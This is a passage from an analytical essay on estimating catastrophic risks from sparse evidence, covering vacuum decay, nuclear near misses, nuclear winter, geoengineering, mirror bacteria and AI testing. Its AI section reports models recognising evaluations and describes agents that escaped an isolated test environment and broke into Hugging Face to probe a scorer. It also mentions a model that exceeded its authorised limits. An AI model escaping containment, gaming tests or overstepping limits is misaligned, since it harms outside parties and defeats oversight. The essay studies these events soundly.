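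Thomas thinks no correction is necessary, even with a fixed time. The model takes it as given that humans became observers at some point, but they had to survive first, and that survival is part of the evidence. If we include it, we get the original limits.

### The date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that would permanently sterilise a planet. They looked for evidence that is not guaranteed by the existence of observers. For most of these disasters, that evidence comes from objects other than Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people could still have existed to notice if Neptune had.

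The probability of vacuum decay is harder to estimate because the decay spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead base their estimate on the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. Suppose that the average time to a disaster is τ. A planet that formed t years after the Big Bang and took another s years to produce observers would escape destruction with probability

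e^(−(t + s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ)

The time that evolution takes appears only in the second factor. If it follows the same pattern on planets of every age, it cancels when we compare early planets with late ones, so we don't need to know how long evolution usually takes. If τ is one billion years, a planet that formed when the Earth did would be e^(−4), or about 1/55, as likely to produce surviving observers as a similar planet that formed four billion years earlier.

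Tegmark and Bostrom combined this factor with an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If these disasters struck any one place every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5% of observers would find that their planet had formed as late as the Earth. If the average were 1.1 billion years, the share would be 0.1%. They conclude that the disasters happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. This result depends on the estimate of planet formation and on treating humans as typical observers.

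Thomas considers this detour unnecessary because the absence of any vacuum decay reaching us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang already supports a stronger limit. The chance of escaping for that long is e^(−13.7/τ), which is 5% when τ is about 4.6 billion years. The two methods differ by less than a factor of two, so the philosophical dispute has little practical effect here. Both limits apply only to natural disasters and to human acts that repeat natural events, such as collisions in a particle accelerator, so they do not cover nuclear war or engineered microbes.

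### What near misses reveal

The record without a nuclear war is short and includes several events that came close to catastrophe. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at a weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding.

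Each event shows that particular safeguards can fail. Satellites can report missiles that do not exist, and most of the steps that arm a bomb can happen by accident. But a catastrophe requires a whole chain of failures. For a war that starts with a false alarm, the yearly probability is roughly

(false alarms per year) × (chance that an alarm leads to a launch)

and the second factor itself combines what the officer does, what the leaders believe and whether they decide to fire. Close calls are good evidence about the first factor. They say much less about the second, because nobody has seen that part of the chain fail.

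Suppose, with invented figures, that there have been five serious false alarms in 80 years and none led to a launch. Someone who started by treating every value of the chance that an alarm leads to a launch as equally likely should now put that chance at 1 in 7, using the formula 1/(k + 2) for k alarms without a launch. Multiplying it by the yearly rate of alarms gives a yearly risk of 5/80 × 1/7, or about 0.9%. Now suppose that historians find records of fifteen more alarms from the same period. The rate quadruples to one alarm every four years, but the chance that an alarm leads to a launch falls to 1 in 22, because twenty alarms have now passed without one. The yearly risk becomes 1.1%, which is only about a quarter higher than the first estimate.

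Someone who has studied launch procedures might instead have good reason to put the second factor at 1 in 1,000. With five alarms, the yearly risk is then about 1 in 16,000. The same close calls therefore fit estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The second factor may also vary greatly, since leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. We could learn little from five alarms in calm years about a sixth on a day when both sides expected war. Close calls are more useful for finding weak safeguards to repair than for calculating the risk of the whole chain.

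Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to suggest that human-made extinction risks exceed natural ones. They take the lower end of Kennedy's estimate, a one-in-three chance of war, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction through nuclear winter. On those assumptions, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, which is more than four times their loosest upper limit on the annual natural risk and more than 250 times their tightest.

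Both inputs are guesses, and the crisis could not test the second. The comparison also uses the worst year of the nuclear age. Averaged over 80 years, the same risk is about 1 in 240,000 a year, below the loosest natural limit but more than three times the tightest. The conclusion may well be correct, but it needs evidence about ordinary years and nuclear winter as well as the crisis.

### Few data and fat tails

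The survival record puts an upper limit on how often catastrophes occur. Weitzman's 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change deals with uncertainty about how severe they could be. People often estimate severity from the spread of past observations, but a small number of observations cannot show exactly how widely outcomes vary. This uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be if the spread were known.

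Suppose ten past observations follow a bell curve with a known average, and we use them to estimate the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If our estimate were exactly right, an outcome five standard deviations below the average would have a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. But the true spread might be larger. If we start with a standard prior that sets no upper limit on the spread, averaging over all the spreads that could have produced the data gives a different curve, called Student's t distribution. Under this curve, the same outcome has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. For an outcome ten estimated standard deviations below the average, the probability rises from about 1 in 10²³ to about 1 in 1.3 million. The new curve has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities shrink only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

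Weitzman then considers how much people would value extra consumption in each outcome. In a utility function that economists often use, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Suppose that each standard deviation below the average halves consumption. Under the bell curve, probabilities soon fall much faster than fourfold per step, so the most extreme outcomes hardly matter. Under the fat-tailed curve, probabilities fall by a smaller factor at each step. From the sixth halving onwards that factor is less than four, so each further step adds more to the expected value of an extra unit than the one before. The twentieth halving adds about 1,600 times as much as the sixth.

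The expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the future is therefore infinite, which seems to mean that people should give up almost everything now to provide it. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite number of observations. To avoid the infinity, he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to avoid catastrophe. The answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which is very hard to estimate.

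The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption falls too slowly to compensate. If either condition fails, the expected value can be finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is possible again. Nordhaus still thought Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions.

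Both conditions are open to doubt. The first relies on outcomes that make little sense, because people would die long before twenty halvings cut their consumption to about a millionth of its usual level. Broome's doubt about unlimited losses applies here too. The second condition fails if physical evidence rules out spreads above some maximum, because the tail then becomes thin again.

Even a finite loss can be large enough for the tail to dominate the expected loss. In the example with ten observations, outcomes beyond ten standard deviations add at most 1/1.3 million of the worst possible loss to the expected loss. That is negligible for a ruined harvest, but may not be for human extinction. Weitzman's rough estimates for eventual warming include a 1% chance of more than 20°C. They imply a probability far above 1 in 1.3 million that the planet reaches a state Snyder-Beattie and colleagues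 describe as largely uninhabitable because of heat. With probabilities that high, extreme outcomes could decide climate policy even if no loss is infinite, but the decision would rest on estimates for temperatures far outside human experience.

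## What tests of parts and natural analogues show about the whole

Researchers cannot cause a catastrophe to study it, but they can test parts of one in advance. They can also study a natural analogue, an event that nobody arranged as a test but that resembles the feared one closely enough to check a model of it. Either way, they must infer from what they observed how the feared event would unfold. That inference was fairly direct for particle colliders, because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times. It is much less direct for nuclear winter, solar geoengineering, mirror-image bacteria and advanced AI systems.

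### The chain from a nuclear war to a failed harvest

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a 5,000-megaton war would produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke and cool the northern continents to about −23°C. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), larger studies later in the decade moderated the most extreme forecasts but still found that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling.

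The US Congress later asked for a new review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee, which did no modelling of its own, divided the problem into a chain of steps: which weapons hit which targets, what burns, how much soot the fires give off, how high the soot rises, how far the planet cools, and what happens to ecosystems and societies. It notes that uncertainty accumulates along this chain, so estimates of the final effects are the least certain.

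The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Physicists understand from first principles how sunlight passes through air, and they are confident that thicker smoke means less light at the ground. How much less depends on the size, shape and composition of the particles, which nobody knows for the smoke of a nuclear war. The behavior of the fires is even harder to predict. The 1945 bomb on Hiroshima started a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area, possibly because there was less to burn. Modern cities also contain different materials, so the committee warns that past urban fires may be poor analogues.

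How long smoke stays in the air depends heavily on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within about a week. In the stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, there is almost no rain, and smoke can stay for years. Black smoke can rise part of the way there without the fire's heat. Sunlight heats the soot, the soot heats the air around it, and the warm air rises, carrying the soot with it. Researchers call this self-lofting, and nuclear winter models rely on it.

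### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells and other installations in Kuwait. Sagan had said on television in January that the effects of such fires could resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America the next year. Turco adapted the methods of the nuclear winter studies and found that a significant amount of smoke might rise almost to the stratosphere and spread thinly over the Northern Hemisphere. The main fear was that the smoke would cool Asia enough to stop the summer monsoon.

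Others expected much smaller effects. According to Discover (1992), the atmospheric scientist Richard Small assumed the fires would produce less smoke and predicted most of it would rise only about three kilometres. British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected only a small effect on global temperatures.

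The milder forecasts were much closer to what happened. Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the monsoon arrived. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, report measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June 1991. The smoke absorbed 75–80% of the sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf region, so the local effect was large. But Hobbs and Radke found no smoke above about 6 kilometres, and the stratosphere there begins at about 13 kilometres.

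Hobbs and Radke used the aircraft's measurements of the smoke to identify which steps of the pessimistic forecasts had failed. The fires burned efficiently and gave off only about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case forecasts had predicted. Salt from the wells made the smoke paler. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days. Midday sunlight heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day, which should have made it rise, and some of it did. But the fires were not intense enough to push it through the stable layers of air above Kuwait.

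The forecasts of disaster had extrapolated smoke production and self-lofting from small experimental fires, and in that sense the test of the parts had misled people about the whole. But *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) was right that the forecasts' failure did not refute nuclear winter. Kuwait produced less than 1% of the smoke that scientists expected from a full-scale nuclear war, and the smoke came from scattered wells rather than burning cities.

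Hobbs and Radke's measurements suggested that the nuclear winter models' estimates of soot from burning petroleum were too high. The models assumed that 3–10% of the petroleum would turn into soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3–0.6% in the merged plumes. They measured 1.6% and 2.8% for two burning pools of oil, which they thought were more like the oil fires of a nuclear war.

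This matters less than it seems to, because petroleum was expected to supply only about 34% of a war's soot. If we replace the 6% with the average for the two pools, 2.2%, the soot from petroleum falls by 63%, and the total falls by

0.34 × 0.63 = 0.21

or about a fifth. Even if burning oil gave off no soot at all, two-thirds of the estimate would remain. The smoke from Kuwait was also slightly darker than the models assumed for city smoke, so this error went in the opposite direction. An analogue can therefore show that a model's inputs are badly wrong but still leave its main conclusion standing.

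### Smoke that did reach the stratosphere

On 12 August 2017, five thunderclouds formed almost simultaneously over wildfires in British Columbia and carried smoke high into the atmosphere. The US government agency NOAA reports that the smoke rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Scientists had predicted such a rise in the 1980s but had not seen it from a wildfire before. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose further, from 14 to 30 kilometres, between January and March 2020.

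These fires show that smoke can loft itself, which the Kuwait fires had left in doubt. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and a leading nuclear winter researcher, saw the 2017 smoke as confirmation of the models. But Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* puts the smoke from the Canadian fires at about 300,000 tons, of which only 6,000 tons was soot. In one much-studied scenario, a war between India and Pakistan produces 5 million tonnes of soot, about 800 times as much.

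Simulations reproduce the rise of the Australian wildfire smoke well if about 2.5% of it is black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs most light. Some simulations of nuclear war instead assume that the smoke in the stratosphere is pure black carbon, which would rise much faster and higher. The wildfires confirm that smoke rises when sunlight heats it, but they can't show how much black carbon the smoke from a burning city would contain.

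The committee also used the Australian fires to estimate how much of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere. Satellite data suggest that the fires produced about 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles, give or take 5 million. Three studies put the amount in the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 million tonnes. The committee drew many random values from both ranges and estimated the share at 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Dividing the central estimates gives about 15%. This is the best recent test of this step, and its range runs from 1% to 55%.

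According to *Pyrocumulonimbus Events over British Columbia in 2017*, several studies used climate models to work out the properties of the same Canadian smoke, and their conclusions depended strongly on which model they used.

The Australian fires also suggest that smoke particles set off chemical reactions with chlorine that destroy ozone. Scientists knew that other kinds of particles did this, but nobody had been testing for it with smoke. The National Academies committee notes that studies of nuclear war do not yet include these reactions. The models left out this process, as earlier ones did with the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb, but people were able to discover it from a fire before any nuclear war.

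### Where the climate models agree and disagree

Two groups have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Brian Toon, Robock and their colleagues assumed dense cities containing a lot of fuel. In their model, about 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere and cooled the planet by 1.25°C. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires in more detail, using fuel data from an American suburb. In their simulation, only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and they found no statistically significant effect on temperature.

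The two groups disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. They roughly agree on what the soot would do to the climate once there. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere of their own model, the simulated climate cooled by as much as 2°C. The two groups also found similar losses of sunlight at the ground for that amount, 15 and 13 watts per square metre. Data from more wildfires would only partly settle the disagreement, because forests don't contain the same fuel as an Indian city or an American suburb.

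A planner can take the risk seriously without settling the dispute. If each estimate is equally likely to be right, the expected amount of soot is about 2.6 million tonnes, more than half the higher figure. The planner would need a strong reason to favour the lower estimate before treating the expected loss of sunlight as small.

The models also differ on how long soot lasts. For the same 5 million tonnes, the National Academies committee found that soot takes from two or three years in one model to about eight in another to fall to 37% of its original amount. If we take 2.5 years for the first model, 14% of the soot is left after five years, compared with 54% in the second. Farmers might get through the first case on food reserves and imports, but not the second.

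Scaling up from small amounts of smoke is also unreliable. Up to about 5 million tonnes, each million tonnes of soot removes about 2.7 watts of sunlight per square metre. Beyond that, each additional tonne removes less, because there is less light left to block. The share of direct sunlight that passes through smoke is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, grows with the amount of smoke. An optical depth of 2 lets through 14% and an optical depth of 4 lets through 2%, so doubling the smoke removes only another 12% of the original light.

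Extrapolating from wildfires can also underestimate the cooling, because no wildfire is nearly large enough to test the effect of snow. Once it is cold enough for snow to replace rain, the white ground reflects more sunlight, which causes further cooling.

Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect a nuclear winter to bring severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. He thinks both groups have political motives, though he criticizes the weapons laboratories more, for not collaborating with civilian researchers. This division is a good reason to want shared tests, but it doesn't show which group is right. Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, made one of the better forecasts about the Kuwait oil fires in 1991.

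The committee recommends that different teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming, to find which step produces each disagreement. This would show whether results differ because of the models or because of their assumptions, but it would not reveal an error that all the models share. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

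### Solar geoengineering: when the test is the deployment

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms reflective droplets. Volcanic eruptions are a better natural analogue for this than any available for nuclear winter. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C the following year. The Asian monsoon weakened, and the ozone layer thinned.

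The Pinatubo eruption therefore showed that such droplets can cool the planet, and it pointed to some side effects. But it produced the droplets in a single pulse, and they fell out of the stratosphere within a year or two, before the climate had fully responded. A geoengineering programme would have to maintain them for decades.

Robock and three colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody can fully test stratospheric sulphur injection without doing it. One reason is that new sulphur dioxide would enter air that already contained droplets, and theory predicts that much of it would enlarge those droplets. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall faster, so a programme would need more sulphur than the Pinatubo eruption suggests. A small release into clean air cannot show how strong this effect is.

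The other reason is the noise of ordinary weather. Suppose that the global temperature varies randomly by about σ = 0.1°C from year to year, and that we compare the average of n years of spraying with the average of the n years before. A cooling of Δ stands out from the noise, at roughly 95% confidence, when

n = 8σ²/Δ²

A cooling of 0.5°C would be detectable within a year, but 0.1°C would take eight years and 0.05°C would take 32. Halving the cooling quadruples the time needed to detect it, for the same reason that Weinberg needed so many mice to study low doses of radiation. Regional rainfall is noisier than global temperature, so changes in it would take longer still to detect. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009, each of which released a tenth or less as much sulphur as Pinatubo, had no measurable effect on the climate.

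A programme large enough to give a clear answer could also do harm. Climate simulations suggest that releasing a quarter of Pinatubo's sulphur every year would reduce summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. Stopping a long trial suddenly would also be unsafe, because the warming it had masked would return much faster than it had built up.

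MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a deployment well below full scale could provide meaningful tests within a decade. They simulated how a test's strength and length affect what it can show. A ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could usefully constrain estimates of how strongly global temperature responds. They accepted that measuring the effect on regional rainfall might take several decades, and that no short test can reveal effects that appear only slowly.

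The two groups disagree less than they seem to. The test that MacMynowski and colleagues describe would cover the whole planet for ten years, and whether it was called a test would probably not matter to people in a country that had a drought during those years. But the strength of the trial does matter, because a weaker one puts less at risk and is easier to end. The pilot project in the earlier example involved the same trade-off.

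Researchers can answer narrower questions with much smaller experiments. Harvard University's SCoPEx team planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. That is about a ten-billionth of the mass that Pinatubo released, so the experiment could not have affected the climate or shown how the climate would respond. In 2021 the team called off a test flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

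The objections were mostly about where the research might lead. Someone who thinks a successful experiment would make deployment more likely can reasonably count that against it, even if the experiment itself is harmless. But they also need to know whether mineral dust damages ozone, because a government might one day start spraying without having found out.

In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor trials. Some would pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it or spray seawater to brighten clouds. In the only stratospheric trial, a balloon would expose a few milligrams of mineral dust to the conditions there and bring the dust back down. Such trials can show how a material ages or whether a nozzle works. Predicting the effects on monsoons still depends on climate models and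 observations of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption.

### Mirror bacteria: a warning drawn from components

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and none could plausibly evolve from ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating one, warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought making one was at least ten years away.

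The evidence about mirror bacteria comes from studies of components. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and experiments with mirror molecules suggest that they often fail to recognise the reversed shape. Many of the viruses and other organisms that limit bacterial populations also depend on molecular shape. Scientists infer that a mirror bacterium might escape many of these defences at once, infect a wide range of plants and animals, including people, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

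Each part of the argument has partial analogues in nature. People born with certain immune deficiencies can die of infections that are mild in most other people, and some species spread rapidly after reaching a continent where they have no natural enemies. But nobody has observed an organism with all of these advantages. A mirror bacterium would also have disadvantages, because much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would be in the wrong form for it. One of the main uncertainties is whether it could grow well enough outside a laboratory to be dangerous.

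How worrying the argument is depends on whether the defences would fail independently. Suppose four defences stand between a mirror bacterium and a catastrophe, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6%. But the defences all depend on molecular shape, so a single cause might defeat them all, as with the safety valves in the factory hall. In the extreme case, where if one fails they all fail, the chance is 50%.

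Scientists can safely test part of the claim that mirror bacteria could be dangerous by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Testing the whole claim would require making a living mirror cell, which would create the hazard being studied. Keeping the experiment small would not help much, because a single escaped cell could multiply. Unlike the modified mousepox virus, a mirror bacterium might threaten many species at once.

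Few scientists have since argued for creating a mirror cell, but they disagree about how far short of that point research should stop. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning included no call to stop studying them. But some of the tools that would make large mirror molecules cheap to produce would also bring a mirror cell closer. Some scientists want limits on those tools now, because the remaining steps might become so easy that they could not be controlled. Others reply that a mirror cell is still far off and that early limits would sacrifice real medical benefits to prevent a speculative harm.

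The reasoning about irreversible acts supports a firm limit on making a mirror cell. Most of the known benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell, so the limit would sacrifice few of them. The case for limiting the tools is less clear. A temporary limit can be lifted, but any deaths for lack of a drug in the meantime would also be irreversible. The answer depends on how many steps would remain between a given tool and a mirror cell, which researchers can study without taking those steps.

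### AI systems: testing the real thing in the wrong conditions

Developers can test an actual AI system before they release it, but they can't easily reproduce the situations in which it might cause a catastrophe. For example, researchers can't have an untrained person try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they test whether models help novices with harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills.

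In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four of 77 people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) in the internet-only group. The result is reassuring about the models tested, because many people had expected them to help a great deal.

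With so few successes, though, the trial cannot estimate the effect of AI precisely. A rough 95% interval runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points in the share of people completing the tasks to an increase of about 6 points, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably more capable. Developers replace models faster than a careful trial of this kind can be finished. The results are weak evidence about trained biologists, who would not struggle with the same parts of the work.

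Other tests measure what an AI system tends to do, rather than what it helps people to do. The problem with these tests is that the system, unlike soot or bacteria, may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect discrimination earns 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

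A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and one that does behave differently may not be hiding harmful aims. It may just have learned that certain kinds of question call for certain kinds of answer. But if a system can tell trials from real use, the 3/n limit on its failure rate applies only to the trials. Running more trials of the same kind would tighten that limit but reveal nothing more about how the system behaves outside them. The same problem arises with the mock dictator of a town.

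Making a test more realistic makes it harder to recognise, but can also make it more dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

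The incident was an attack on a real company, so it is better evidence than a simulation. It showed that agents could coordinate and get past safeguards their developers had trusted, in pursuit of something as ordinary as a test score. It was also survivable, and other developers could learn from it, which Wildavsky would have recognised as learning from error. But in the models of gradual adoption, a small step is safe because someone has chosen the size of the possible error in advance. Nobody had done that here, and people found out how far the agents could get only after the attack.

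Tests can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. As with methods of detecting deception, a failure like this is easier to interpret than a success, so it is consistent for developers to treat a failed test as decisive and a passed one as weak evidence.

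### Scale, containment and behaviour under test

The four cases differ in how far the best evidence is from the event that people fear:

| Case | Closest evidence so far | What it leaves out | Can people contain a more direct test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear winter | Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere | Burning cities and far more soot | No |
| Solar geoengineering | One large volcanic eruption | Decades of repeated spraying | Only if it is too small to affect the climate |
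| Mirror bacteria | Mirror molecules and ordinary infections | A living mirror cell | Perhaps, but one escape could be irreversible |
| AI systems | Evaluations of the systems themselves | A real opportunity to do great harm | Not reliably, as the July 2026 break-in showed |

Results are easiest to extrapolate to a larger scale when the same physical laws apply at both scales and the effect grows in proportion to the cause. Both conditions seem to hold for soot up to about 5 million tonnes. For geoengineering, the main gap is in duration, because Pinatubo released about four times as much sulphur as a programme might use in a year. Mirror bacteria differ from mirror molecules in kind rather than scale, because increasing the quantity of molecules does not produce a cell that can reproduce. Once such a cell exists, its numbers can grow without further help from people.

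Containment matters most where people have to create the thing they want to study, such as a mirror bacterium or an AI system. Wildfires and eruptions will happen anyway, so studying them adds no danger and only requires having instruments ready. In 2010 Robock and his colleagues complained that no satellite system could properly track droplets in the stratosphere, and that a spare instrument that could have helped was sitting on a shelf at NASA. Missing an eruption for lack of an instrument wastes one of the few safe sources of evidence about the whole planet.

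Soot and sulphur can also behave differently in large amounts than in small ones, but for reasons physicists can study. An AI system's behaviour may depend on whether it recognises a test, and the people running the test may have no independent way to tell. They can try to make the test harder to recognise by giving the system what looks like real access to the outside world. But the more convincing that access is, the more they depend on containment, and the Hugging Face break-in happened when such containment failed.
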